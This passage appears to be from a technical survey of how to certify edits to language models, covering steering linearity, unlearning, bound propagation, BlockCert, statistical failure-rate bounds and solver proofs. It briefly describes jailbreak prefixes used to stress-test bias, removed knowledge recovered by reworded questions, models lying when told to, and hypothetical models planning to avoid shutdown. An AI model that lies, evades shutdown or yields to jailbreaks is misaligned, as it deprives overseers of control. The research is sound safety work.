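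Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add two difficulties. The first concerns self-attention, the step in which each token takes in information from other tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the rate at which self-attention's output can change with its input grows without limit as the inputs get larger. Known bounds therefore hold only for inputs within a bounded region, and even there the maximum rate depends on the length of the prompt. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that this maximum is at most a constant times the square root of the number of tokens, and that this growth is tight for reasonable lengths.

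The second difficulty is depth. When one function feeds into another, the limit on how fast the combination changes is the product of the two limits. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) uses this rule to bound a whole transformer. For a chain of 24 functions, each with a limit of 2, the product is about 17 million, even if the real network never changes nearly that fast. This product limits the rate of change, whereas L limits the change in the gradient, but a proof of L has to go through the same layers and is usually loose for the same reason. Uddin and colleagues avoid L by propagating bounds through the network.

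It is much easier to estimate L by computing gradients at random edits and taking the fastest change found, but this gives at best a lower limit on L, because the sample may miss the place where the gradient changes fastest. The proof needs an upper limit. A method named CLEVER similarly sampled gradients to estimate how fast a classifier's output can change, and from that how large a perturbation the classifier can withstand. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) shows that CLEVER can overestimate this size when the sampled gradients are misleadingly small. A sampled L can help an engineer choose a cap, but it can't support a certificate because it can also be misleadingly small.

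Measuring the curvature at the starting point improves the prediction but leaves a similar gap. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of a first-order estimate into a quadratic part, which takes one extra computation per direction to estimate, and a smaller cubic part. Limiting the cubic part requires an assumption about how fast the curvature changes, so a proof would need a bound on that rate instead.

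### How far steering stays linear

Since no published L seems to be available for a pretrained language model of useful size, the evidence about linearity comes from measurements. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a LessWrong post of May 2026, estimates how far one can push along a steering direction before the linear prediction breaks down. It uses three numbers from the starting point, namely the first, second and third derivatives of the model's loss along the direction. If these are a, b and c, the radius is the push α at which the curved terms reach a chosen fraction ε of the linear one:

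|b|α/2 + |c|α²/6 = ε|a|

For example, the radius is 0.5 when a = 1, b = 2, c = 0 and ε = 0.5. The formula ignores every term beyond the third, so it is a diagnostic and not a bound.

The tests covered eight language models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. On inputs where both the predicted and measured radius could be resolved, the correlation between them ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. At the usual strength, which adds the direction once at full length, the linear prediction failed on 52% to 100% of inputs across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, with a median of 92%.

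Similar failures appear in attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate what would happen if an activation took its value from another prompt. Researchers can test the linearisation directly by making the replacement and comparing the true effect with the estimate. In the LessWrong study, the gradient captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect, depending on the model and layer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the estimates and the true effects in the robot-control model π0.5 (r = 0.089). The kind of perturbation with the largest positive estimate had a negative measured effect. Agreement was better in another model, so one model's result doesn't reliably predict another's.

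Attention explains some of these failures. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight w becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/w). If the weight is 0.001, its gradient with respect to the score is also about 0.001. When the score rises by 6.9, the linear prediction for the new weight is 0.008, but the true weight is 0.5. An edit that makes the model attend to a word it used to ignore can therefore have a large effect that the linear prediction mostly misses.

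The error may be concentrated in a few places. In a test on GPT-2, an older, smaller language model, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components carried 80% of the total error, so measuring those exactly removes most of it. The error also depends on the edit's direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removes from a steering vector the few directions in which the loss curves most. This shortens the vector by less than 3% but lowers the limit on the curvature along it by a factor of 1.7 to 12. An engineer could use this to choose an edit with a smaller remainder, though L must still hold for every other edit the claim covers.

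Some steering results look linear. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), straight lines fit the response of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to steering on five moral themes with an R² of at least 0.90, so they account for at least 90% of the variation. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), by contrast, fitted response curves and rejected a proportional effect. Even an R² of 0.90 would be weak support for a certificate, because R² measures how well a line fits overall, while a certificate depends on the largest error in any single case.

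"Linear" can also describe how a model represents a behaviour, which is separate from whether the margin changes linearly with the push. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-option questions and concluded that steering is unreliable when one direction poorly approximates the model's representation of the behaviour. That is a reason to search for a better edit, but even a direction that represents a behaviour well can produce a margin that curves sharply as the push grows.

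An edit can also succeed well outside the region where linearisation holds. The LessWrong author tried using the radius to set the strength of an unlearning edit, which should make a model forget dangerous knowledge without losing general ability. The standard fixed strength achieved both. At every tolerance tried, the radius-based strength removed less of the knowledge and still pushed general ability below the required floor. The fixed strength was 3.1 to 53.7 times larger, depending on the tolerance, so a linear screen capped at the radius would have excluded the edit that worked.

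### What the norm cap does

Every edit within a cap of ρ has a remainder of at most (L/2)ρ². The cap also limits collateral change. Suppose another prompt has a margin of −0.2, a gradient of norm 0.15 and an L of 0.08. Under a cap of 1, its margin can rise by at most 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, so it stays negative. This proves preservation before anyone chooses an edit, because no edit within the cap can make that prompt unsafe.

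Engineers usually set such limits by experiment. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates, for example because the model produces much the same text whatever the prompt, and then looking below that limit for the best strength that meets a minimum quality. This gives a sensible working cap but doesn't prove anything about the edits below it.

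The choice of norm decides which edits count as small. The edit (−0.5, −1) has a Euclidean norm of 1.118, but its largest component is 1 in absolute value. With a cap of 1, the linear screen fails under the Euclidean norm but passes if the cap applies to the largest component. This difference can grow with the number of components. A steering vector with 1,024 components, each at most 0.1 in absolute value, can have a Euclidean norm as high as 3.2. The cap and L therefore have to use the same norm, or the proof needs a conversion between the two norms.

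The size of a weight edit is also partly arbitrary. In the one-hidden-layer network from the first section, doubling W₁ and b₁ and halving W₂ leaves every output unchanged. But the hidden activations are twice as large, so an edit of the same size to W₂ has twice the effect. The same cap therefore allows different changes in behaviour in two networks that compute the same function.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) controls the edit more meaningfully than by its length alone. The method keeps the activation's length fixed, requires the edit to point close enough to the intended direction, and chooses the edit that does the least collateral damage within those limits.

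The edited layer matters because the layers after it can add curvature. At the output layer, each logit is a sum of weights multiplied by activations. Editing only those weights doesn't change the activations, so the margin is exactly linear in the edit and L is zero. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) uses this linearity to prove preservation. If an edit can change the winning token's logit by at most 0.7 and a rival's by at most 0.2, and the winner leads by 1, the rival can't overtake it. An edit to an early layer passes through all the later ones, so its remainder is much harder to bound. But an output-layer edit can only reweight information in the last activations, so the easiest layer to certify may not be the best one to edit.

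### Why a small edit can still do damage

A cap on Δ limits changes in behaviour only if there is also a limit on how strongly the network responds to Δ. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), setting a few weights to zero raised OLMo-7B's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on easy science questions fell less, from 73.3% to 60.5%. Magnitude alone did not identify such weights, since zeroing weights chosen by magnitude in five other models had no measurable effect.

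In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues describe one way small edits can do disproportionate damage. They measure how much a layer's activations vary in different directions. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activations vary about 40 million times more in the strongest direction than in the weakest, so a change that is negligible in the strongest direction can swamp the normal signal in the weakest. Ren and colleagues don't claim that weak directions carry important information, and they treat the first-order approximation behind their analysis as a working hypothesis.

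A norm cap does reject some disastrous edits. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) examines ROME, a method that changes one fact by editing one weight matrix. An edit that placed China in Antarctica made the whole model collapse. Its norm was about a thousand times outside the usual range, so even a loose cap would have rejected it.

But an edit's size often fails to explain its effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) examined why full fine-tuning on insecure code taught Qwen2.5 a narrow habit rather than broad misbehaviour. Limiting the norm of the weight change did not produce the broad misbehaviour, which counts against the explanation that the change was too large. The structure of the change explained the outcome better than its size.

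### A bound at fixed layer inputs

Some methods bound an edit's effect on a single layer while holding that layer's inputs fixed. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) used such a bound to make models less willing to lie when told to. They ran each model on pairs of prompts, one asking for a false answer and the other for a truthful one, and measured how active each input to a layer was. Their method scores each weight by multiplying its size by a weighted difference in input activity between the two kinds of prompt. It then rescales the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix.

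For each output of a layer, the average change over a set of prompts is at most

B = |α| × the sum, over the selected weights, of |weight| × average input activity

where α is the strength of the edit and −1 deletes the selected weights. The bound follows from the triangle inequality. With the default settings, if every selected weight has a positive score, B for truthful prompts is at most 0.37 times B for prompts that ask for lies. This motivates the choice of weights, since the edit should disturb truthful answers less.

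Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues state that the bound gives no guarantee about the edited model's behaviour. The edit changes many layers, so later layers no longer receive the inputs that the calculation holds fixed. The 4% budget also usually includes some weights without a positive score, and the ratio of 0.37 need not apply to them. Finally, the result compares upper limits rather than actual changes, and the prompt with the lower limit can have the larger change. Suppose an edit deletes two weights, 1 and −1. If their inputs are 3 and 3 on a prompt that asks for a lie, the limit is 6, but the two changes cancel and the output stays the same. If their inputs are 1 and −1 on a truthful prompt, the limit is only 2, but the output changes by 2.

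Even an exact measure of the change wouldn't show whether the edit makes the model more honest, so that has to be tested. On two sets of questions that ordered the model to lie, the edit raised the average share of honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% and from 54.5% to 79.4%. Honesty can change very differently from the bound, which grows steadily with the edit's strength. Under a looser selection rule, Llama-3.1-8B answered honestly 84.1% of the time at a strength of −0.5, 88.2% at −0.75 and 51.3% at the full strength of −1. Perplexity more than doubled at that last setting, and the selection procedure rejected it.

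### A first-order study of forgetting

The most detailed test of first-order bounds on language models concerns ordinary fine-tuning. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, used measurements from the start of training to try to predict which facts a model would keep. Such a prediction is a preservation claim, but a statistical one, because the order of the training examples is random. Their margin, which has the opposite sign to the one used so far, is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative, so the model forgets a fact when the margin falls below zero.

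In the main set-up, a model first learned 320 invented facts. Su and Zhang protected 64 of them, trained the model on 128 new facts for 40 steps and checked whether it retained the protected ones. They used models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. During one reference run, they nudged the parameters in eight directions, replayed the rest of the training and recorded how each margin changed.

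The resulting linear model was very accurate for small changes. At the lowest learning rate, its predictions correlated with the measured changes in margin at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on it failed on new data. For Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had checked the linear model up to a parameter change of 0.080, but forgetting a typical fact takes a change of about 1.4. Random variation between runs alone moves the parameters by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run leaves the region where they had checked it.

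They then turned to a more modest question, the probability that a margin ever falls to a boundary just above zero. Let a be the smallest distance between the fact's margin and that boundary in the reference run. Let R limit the error that comes from changes in the response coefficients during training, V be the estimated variance and c the largest effect of a single step. If R is smaller than a, the probability under the linear model is at most

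exp( −(a − R)² / ( 2 ( V + c(a − R)/3 ) ) )

Su and Zhang certify a fact if this bound is below 0.05. The complete bound uses the measured R, while the simplified bound sets R to zero. For a fact with a = 0.5, V = 0.01 and c = 0.01, the simplified bound is about 0.00002, so the fact passes. If R is 0.3, the complete bound is about 0.15 and the fact fails. If R is 0.6, the complete bound doesn't apply.

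The screened bound was meant to keep the simplified bound where it seemed safe. It applied one bound to each condition, meaning one combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed. To select the bound, the screen divided a by the square root of V for each fact that the simplified bound certified. If the median of these values was at least 30, it used the simplified bound. Otherwise it used the more cautious Azuma bound, which replaces the estimated variance with a worst case.

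Su and Zhang tested each bound with repeated training runs, usually 32 per condition. They counted a condition as a violation if the model forgot at least one certified fact significantly more often than the bound allowed.

| Bound | Violations in 41 earlier conditions | Facts certified | Violations in 71 new conditions | Facts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 7 | 80% | 7 | 82% |
| Screened | 0 | 64% | 6 | 69% |
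| Complete | 0 | 31% | 0 | 19% |
| Azuma | 0 | 22% | 0 | 14% |

The screen passed on the earlier conditions, and Su and Zhang fixed its threshold before the main new study. In that study, the screened bound was violated in five of the 31 usable conditions. The limit was four, because a rule with a 5% chance of failing in each condition would fail in more than four of them at most 5% of the time.

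It failed because a median, like an average margin, is a poor guide to the worst fact. In the failing conditions the median was between 32 and 56, well above the threshold, but a few facts had an R at least as large as a. The simplified bound omits R and certified those facts anyway. R was at least as large as a for all 34 facts on which the bound failed, across the old and new conditions.

The complete bound excludes such facts, and it held in all 112 conditions. The model forgot none of the certified facts in 34,256 pairings of a fact with a training run. However, the bound certified only 24% of the eligible facts and excluded many that the model retained in every run.

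R is also limited, because it corrects only for changes in the response coefficients along one reference run and not for the remainder, which is the gap between the linear model and the real one. On the facts where the simplified bound failed, margins varied between runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. The guarantee would carry over to the real model only if the true margin stayed within a known distance of the linear one throughout training. Su and Zhang say that they have not verified this assumption and that a high correlation is not enough to establish it. The proof of the complete bound therefore covers only the linear model, though the bound's record on real models is strong experimental evidence.

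## What does a fixed set of prompts leave unproved?

Running an edited model on every listed prompt and ordering gives an exact worst-case margin, but only for that list. Two edited models can have identical margins on every listed prompt and still give opposite answers to an unlisted prompt.

Unlearning can change a model's answers to one set of questions but barely affect its answers when the questions are reworded. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* They wrote up to eight questions, in several formats, about each of 170 claims from computer science papers. They divided the questions into two sets and trained the language model OLMo-3-7B to forget the answers in one set. With one common method, the model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on that set, but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the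 other set, which asks about the same claims.

Forgetting sometimes carried over to questions not used in training. On claims from retracted papers, another method cut Llama-3-8B's rate of exact answers from about 85% to 33% on the training questions and from 76% to 13% on the others. But the model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from about 65% to 51%, so some of the apparent forgetting may be general damage to the model.

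Questions that take several steps of reasoning can also recover knowledge that an edit hides from direct questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for five unlearning methods and most of the models tested, multi-step questions recovered the removed knowledge more often than single-step questions did. Similarly, a proof about prompts that ask for a shutdown doesn't cover a request to plan a night of maintenance that includes a shutdown.

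### BlockCert: how far the outputs move

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which updates the activations it receives. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches a certificate to each block. The method copies the block into an explicit form, runs the copy and the original on a set of recorded prompts, and reports the largest difference between their outputs on any token. The certificate also contains cryptographic hashes of the files, so anyone can confirm they have the same weights and recompute the figures. An extension compares an edited model with the original in the same way.

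A theorem combines the differences for single blocks into a bound for the whole model. Let ε_i be the largest difference for block i, and let L_i be the block's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much it can magnify a difference between two inputs. If F is the original model, F̂ the model built from the copies, and n the number of blocks, then

‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σ ε_i × ( L_{i+1} × … × L_{n−1} )

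Suppose a model has two blocks with differences of 0.01 and 0.02, and the second block can at most triple a difference from the first. The total difference is then at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.02 = 0.05.

Andric checked the proof of the theorem with the proof assistant Lean, but its assumptions remain unproved for real language models. Each ε_i has to hold for every input, whereas BlockCert measures it on the recorded prompts. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the larger of the two prompt sets had ten prompts and 251 tokens. The theorem also needs a valid Lipschitz constant for every block, which Andric treats as a modelling assumption. The upper limits calculated for five of TinyLlama's 22 blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. A difference in the first block passes through all the later ones, and the limits for four of those multiply to about 3 × 10²¹. The largest difference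 measured in the whole model was about 2.13. Andric acknowledges that the bound is far too large and that the certificates don't cover unseen inputs.

One edit in the paper was meant to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests. It scaled the output of one component in block 15 to 0.33 of its original size, which moved the model's final activations by up to 42.23. By a simple keyword test, the unedited model refused none of 12 harmful requests and the edited model refused three. Both models answered all 12 harmless requests. Knowing that the activations moved by up to 42.23 would not have let anyone predict the number of refusals.

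A tight bound on movement can prove preservation, as a norm cap can, but it can't prove removal. An edit that changes nothing satisfies any such bound, so a margin that starts above zero may stay above zero.

### How a skill can survive between tests

Uddin and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that finite testing cannot certify that a skill has been removed. For any finite set of tests, they build a network that passes them all but still has the skill on some inputs between those tested.

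Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and after the edit the skill's output should be zero or below for every x. Any finite set of tests leaves gaps between the tested inputs. If the tests are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, none falls between 0.41 and 0.49, the interval with centre c = 0.45 and half-width w = 0.04.

Three hidden neurons can produce a bump that fits inside this gap:

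b(x) = β [ ρ(x − (c − w)) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − (c + w)) ]

As before, ρ replaces negative numbers with zero. The bump is zero up to 0.41, rises in a straight line to a peak of βw at 0.45 (which is 4 when β = 100), and falls back to zero at 0.49. It then stays at zero because the three slopes β, −2β and β sum to zero.

The last step lowers the skill's output everywhere by half the peak, which is 2. When the edit removes the skill's main circuit, only the bump and this offset remain.

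| Input x | Bump | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (tested) | 0 | −2 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.47 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 (tested) | 0 | −2 |

Every test gives −2, yet the skill survives for all x between 0.43 and 0.47. That is 4% of the region, and a narrower bump can make the share arbitrarily small. The network also meets the other requirements for a certified edit. Before the edit, the main circuit outweighs the offset, so the skill is present throughout the region. The skill to preserve uses separate neurons, so even a formal proof that the edit preserves it would succeed.

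Any deterministic procedure that approves at least one good edit will also approve a bad one, even if it chooses each test based on earlier answers. If it approves a model that has lost the skill, we can add a bump to that model's output in a gap between the tested inputs, tall enough to lift the output above zero. The new model gives the same answer to the first test, so the procedure runs the same second test, and so on to the same verdict.

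### Where the impossibility result stops

The result doesn't apply to a tester who can look inside the network. The bump in the example has a slope of 100, so a tester who knew from the weights that the output can't change faster than 10 per unit of x could rule it out. If the output were −2 at tests 0.1 apart, it could rise by at most 0.5 between them, and the tests would amount to a proof. For a language model, though, provable limits of this kind are very loose, as the BlockCert figures show.

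The result doesn't cover random testing either, but random tests can miss a small part of the region where the skill survives. If that part is a share δ of the region, m random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − δ)ᵐ. If δ is one in a million, 1,000 random tests all miss it 99.9% of the time.

The proposition also does not apply to a finite set when the tester runs every member, because no untested input remains on which the model could behave differently. Uddin and colleagues verified all 625 possible input sequences of a small transformer that performs additions modulo 5. Text prompts up to a fixed length also form a finite set that could in principle be tested in full, but *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible prompts at about 10^10,000 for a limit of 2,000 tokens. A tester who runs only some of them still cannot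 tell from the results whether the model would pass or fail on an untested prompt.

### Surviving skills in built and trained networks

The two-input network that passed all 40,401 grid points uses the same kind of bump. The skill survives in a band that covers 0.15% of the region. The edit also passed a test of 300 random inputs, but a test of that size misses such a band about 64% of the time. A solver that works from the network's weights found the surviving skill.

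Uddin and colleagues designed that network to fail, so they also looked for the problem in networks they trained in the ordinary way, 80 for each number of inputs from two to five. They found no cases among the 160 networks with two or three inputs and three cases among the 160 with four or five. Each of the three edits passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the preservation checks before the solver produced an input on which the skill survived. These are the pockets that two million random inputs missed, which gave the bound of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ on their share of the input space.

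The three cases show that such a pocket can arise without anyone planting it. They don't show that pockets become more common as inputs are added, because even if the number of inputs made no difference, all three would fall in the larger networks about one time in eight. They also don't provide an estimate of how common pockets are in language models, which are far larger and take a different kind of input.

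### Bounding the failure rate instead

When an engineer can't prove that an edit never fails, the next best thing is to bound how often it fails. Suppose that a prompt drawn at random from some distribution has a probability p of exposing a failure. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

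p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean draws, the bound is 0.99%. If the true failure rate were higher, 300 draws would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When the number of draws n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, so bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean draws, and bounding it at one in a million takes about three million.

*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses the same bound to measure how reliably a system reads events in very long inputs. With 299 draws and no failures, the guaranteed success rate is just over 99%. A single failure lowers it to 98.4%, and guaranteeing 99% with one failure takes 473 draws.

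The draws have to be independent. Twelve prompts in 24 orderings each give 288 results but only 12 independent prompts, so the formula doesn't apply with n = 288. The engineer also has to fix the edit before drawing the prompts. Suppose the engineer tries 160 edits on the same 300 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 2%. If the edits fail independently of one another, there is about a 31% chance that at least one passes all 300. The engineer would then report a bound of 1% for an edit that fails 2% of the time.

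### LLMCert-B as a worked case

LLMCert-B, a method built by Chaudhary and colleagues, uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to measure whether a model's answers show bias when a prompt mentions one demographic group instead of another. It starts with a set of prompts that differ only in the group, such as a sentence about a man and the same sentence about a woman. It draws a random prefix, puts it in front of every prompt, and passes the model's responses to a program that detects bias. After 50 draws, it computes a 95% confidence interval for the probability of an unbiased result. LLMCert-B doesn't certify edits, but an engineer could apply the same procedure to an edited model.

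The prefixes came from three distributions. The first consists of random tokens. The second mixes instructions from known jailbreaks, texts that people write to get around a model's safety training. The third adds noise to a known jailbreak's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.

With only 50 draws, the interval is wide even if every result is unbiased. LLMCert-B allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so 50 unbiased results out of 50 give a lower limit of 0.025^(1/50), or 0.93, and the bias rate could still be as high as 7%. The table shows results averaged over 250 prompt sets about professions. All four models are now old, but comparing the columns still shows how the method works.

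| Model | Unbiased with no prefix | Interval with random prefixes | Interval with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.44 to 0.67 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93 to 1.0 | 0.92 to 1.0 |

The Mistral-7B columns use the same questions and differ only in their prefixes. An engineer who tested the model only with random prefixes would have obtained a valid bound but no warning about jailbreaks.

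Chaudhary and colleagues describe their claims as average-case. A 1% failure rate allows 10,000 failures in a million prompts, while a worst-case bound allows none. The 10,000 failures could all occur on one kind of prompt, such as prompts in which the model has to shut itself down.

Chaudhary and colleagues have a good reason to make the weaker claim. They expect that every model will respond with bias to some prompts, and if so, a worst-case claim over all prompts is false. Their approach also needs no access to the weights, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can only query. But a bound of 1% is weak evidence that an edit has stopped a rare and harmful behaviour.

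The interval also depends on the program that detects bias, which agreed with human judges in 76% of cases on the prompts about professions. Strictly, LLMCert-B bounds how often this program reports no bias. Drawing more samples narrows the interval but doesn't correct the program's mistakes.

### One answer token and the text that follows

A certificate for the STOP/KEEP margin covers one comparison, which the model makes before it writes anything. The text that follows may not agree with that comparison. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *My Answer is C* that the option a chat model ranks highest as its first token is often not the option it chooses in its written answer, even when the prompt tells it to begin with a letter. The model may open with "Sure", for example, or refuse to answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*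 (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the first token is A but the answer is C.

The mismatch between first-token answers and written answers varies from model to model. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on a general knowledge test when the researchers read its answers from the first token, and 50.8% when they read the written answers. For Mistral-7B the two scores were 53.2% and 53.6%. An engineer who wants to use a margin to draw conclusions about a model's written answers therefore has to measure how often that model's first-token and written answers agree.

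The verdict on an edit can also depend on how answers are scored. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Accuracy recovered when the researchers scored each option by the probability of its letter, but not as much when they used the probability of its text.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B. Two of them, NPO and RMU, reduced its accuracy on four-option questions to 28% and 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the model answered in its own words, its response contained the correct answer 70% of the time before unlearning, 16% after RMU and 2% after NPO.

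Even the 2% doesn't show that NPO removed only the hazardous knowledge. On one question where the right answer was B, both edited models chose D. When asked to answer freely, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string. NPO had pushed the logits of all four letters down to similar low values, while tokens that form nonsense scored much higher. A margin between two letters wouldn't reveal this. Fan and colleagues say that choosing a wrong option is "necessary but not sufficient" to indicate successful unlearning.

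Certifying the full text is much harder than certifying one token. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, each prompt has a single output, which the engineer can read. But many systems draw each token at random according to its probability. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so almost any text can occur unless the system excludes unlikely tokens. The claim that the model never writes a plan to avoid shutdown is then false for practically every model, before or after an edit, so a useful claim has to state an upper limit on the probability of such a text.

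*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats the possible outputs for one prompt as a tree that branches at each token. The probability of a text is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. If a harmful text begins with a token of probability 0.1 and the rest has probability 0.02 given that token, the whole text has probability 0.002. With 100,000 possible tokens, the tree for a 20-token answer has 10¹⁰⁰ branches, which is too many to add up, so Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful branches and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a lower bound on the true probability of harm, because any harmful branches the search missed would add to it.

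This bound holds with certainty, whereas a Clopper–Pearson bound holds only at a given confidence level. It can also detect harm too rare to appear in a sample. It could therefore prove that an edit fails a requirement. For example, if the probability of harm has to stay below 0.1% and the harmful branches add up to 0.2%, the edit has failed. The bound can't prove that an edit meets the requirement, because that takes an upper bound.

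A model acting as an agent makes a series of decisions, each from a new prompt that includes the results of earlier actions. A model that answers STOP at the first step could restart the process at the third. A certificate for the first prompt doesn't cover the third prompt, which the engineer may never have listed.

Any proof about free text also needs a rule that decides which texts count as failures. The skills that Uddin and colleagues removed have exact definitions, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, but real harmful capabilities have no comparable definition. Uddin and colleagues therefore say that no one can apply their proofs to real harms until someone develops a way to decide whether an output shows the capability.

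## Which edits have been proved to work on every input in a region?

For skills with an exact definition, Uddin and colleagues have proved removal and preservation for every input in a region. A region sets an allowed range for each number that enters the network, which in a language model means each component of the token embeddings. All the networks are small, and the largest is a two-layer transformer trained for the purpose.

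### Asking a solver for a violation

Uddin and colleagues translate the edited network into constraints for Z3, a widely used solver. They write every weight as an exact fraction and split each use of ρ into two cases. A neuron's output equals its input if the input is positive, and is zero otherwise. They then add a constraint that some input in the region violates the claim they want to prove. If Z3 finds values that meet all the constraints, those values are a counterexample. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, so the claim holds throughout the region.

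Suppose that after an edit the skill's output is g(x) = ρ(x − 0.5) − 0.1, and the claim is that g(x) ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 0.4. The solver looks for an x in that range with g(x) > 0 and has two cases to check:

- If x is above 0.5, the neuron fires and a violation needs x > 0.6, but the range ends at 0.4.
- If x is 0.5 or less, the output is −0.1, which is no violation.

Both cases fail, which proves the claim.

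The same query can be used to find the certified radius. If we extend the range by ε, the claim stays true until the upper end passes 0.6, so the radius is 0.2. At ε = 0.21, the solver would return an input just above 0.6 where the claim fails. Uddin and colleagues find the radius by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint between the largest ε they have proved and the smallest they have refuted. Finding a radius between 0 and 1 to within 0.001 takes at most 12 queries.

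Because the method is complete for these networks, the radius marks where the edited model itself begins to fail. On two small networks with two inputs, the certified regions ended within 0.0039 of the threshold that defines the skill. The gap arose because the model had not learned the threshold perfectly.

The method's weakness is the number of cases it may have to check. Sixteen neurons, each on or off, have 65,536 combinations, and 30 have about a billion. A solver can discard many combinations early, but in the worst case the number it must check still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

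### Covering every token sequence

Uddin and colleagues wanted one proof to cover every token sequence of a given length, plus a little noise on the embeddings. The direct encoding, which has a yes-or-no variable for each possible token at each position, timed out at every size they tried.

The hull relaxation replaces the choice of a single token at each position with a weighted mixture of tokens, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. A real token is a mixture with all its weight on that token, so a proof for all mixtures covers all real sequences. The solver therefore no longer has to branch over tokens.

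The relaxed check can fail even when the claim is true. Suppose there are two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1, and the edited output is 0.3 − |x − 0.5|. Both tokens give −0.2, so removal holds on every real input. But an equal mixture of the two gives 0.3, and the solver returns that mixture as a violation even though no prompt can produce it.

The relaxation did work on what Uddin and colleagues call a threshold-gate transformer. This network uses on-off gates in place of softmax, so its output is piecewise linear, which the solver can handle. It has two attention heads, reads six tokens and represents each token with eight numbers. The target skill, skill A, is detecting whether the input has more opening than closing quotation marks. The circuit for skill A consists of one attention head and three neurons. Switching off only the attention heads or only the neurons left the skill working.

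Ablating the whole circuit removed skill A from every sequence, with noise of up to 0.0156 on the embeddings. A second skill, B, still worked with noise of up to 0.0125, but this radius was 0.0344 before the edit, so it fell by almost two thirds. Tests on ordinary prompts would have missed this loss of robustness, because skill B still works on all of them.

### Bound propagation

Standard transformers use softmax, which involves exponentials, and LayerNorm, which divides activations by their standard deviation. Neither fits the solver's linear constraints. For such a transformer, Uddin and colleagues used CROWN, a sound but incomplete method that computes a worst-case bound layer by layer.

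The simplest form of bound propagation tracks an interval for each quantity. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the margin is

m(x) = ρ(x) − x − 1.2

where the −x reaches the output along a connection that skips the neuron, as happens in transformers. Since ρ(x) is at most 1 and −x is at most 1, the interval bound on the margin is 0.8, which proves nothing. It is loose for the same reason as the bound on x − x − 0.1 in the first section, because the two terms reach their largest values at different inputs.

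CROWN keeps track of how the terms depend on x by using straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ρ(x) never rises above the line 0.5x + 0.5, which joins its values at the two ends. Substituting this line gives

m(x) ≤ −0.5x − 0.7

The right-hand side is largest at x = −1, where it equals −0.2, so the margin is always negative. The bound is exact in this example because m(−1) = −0.2.

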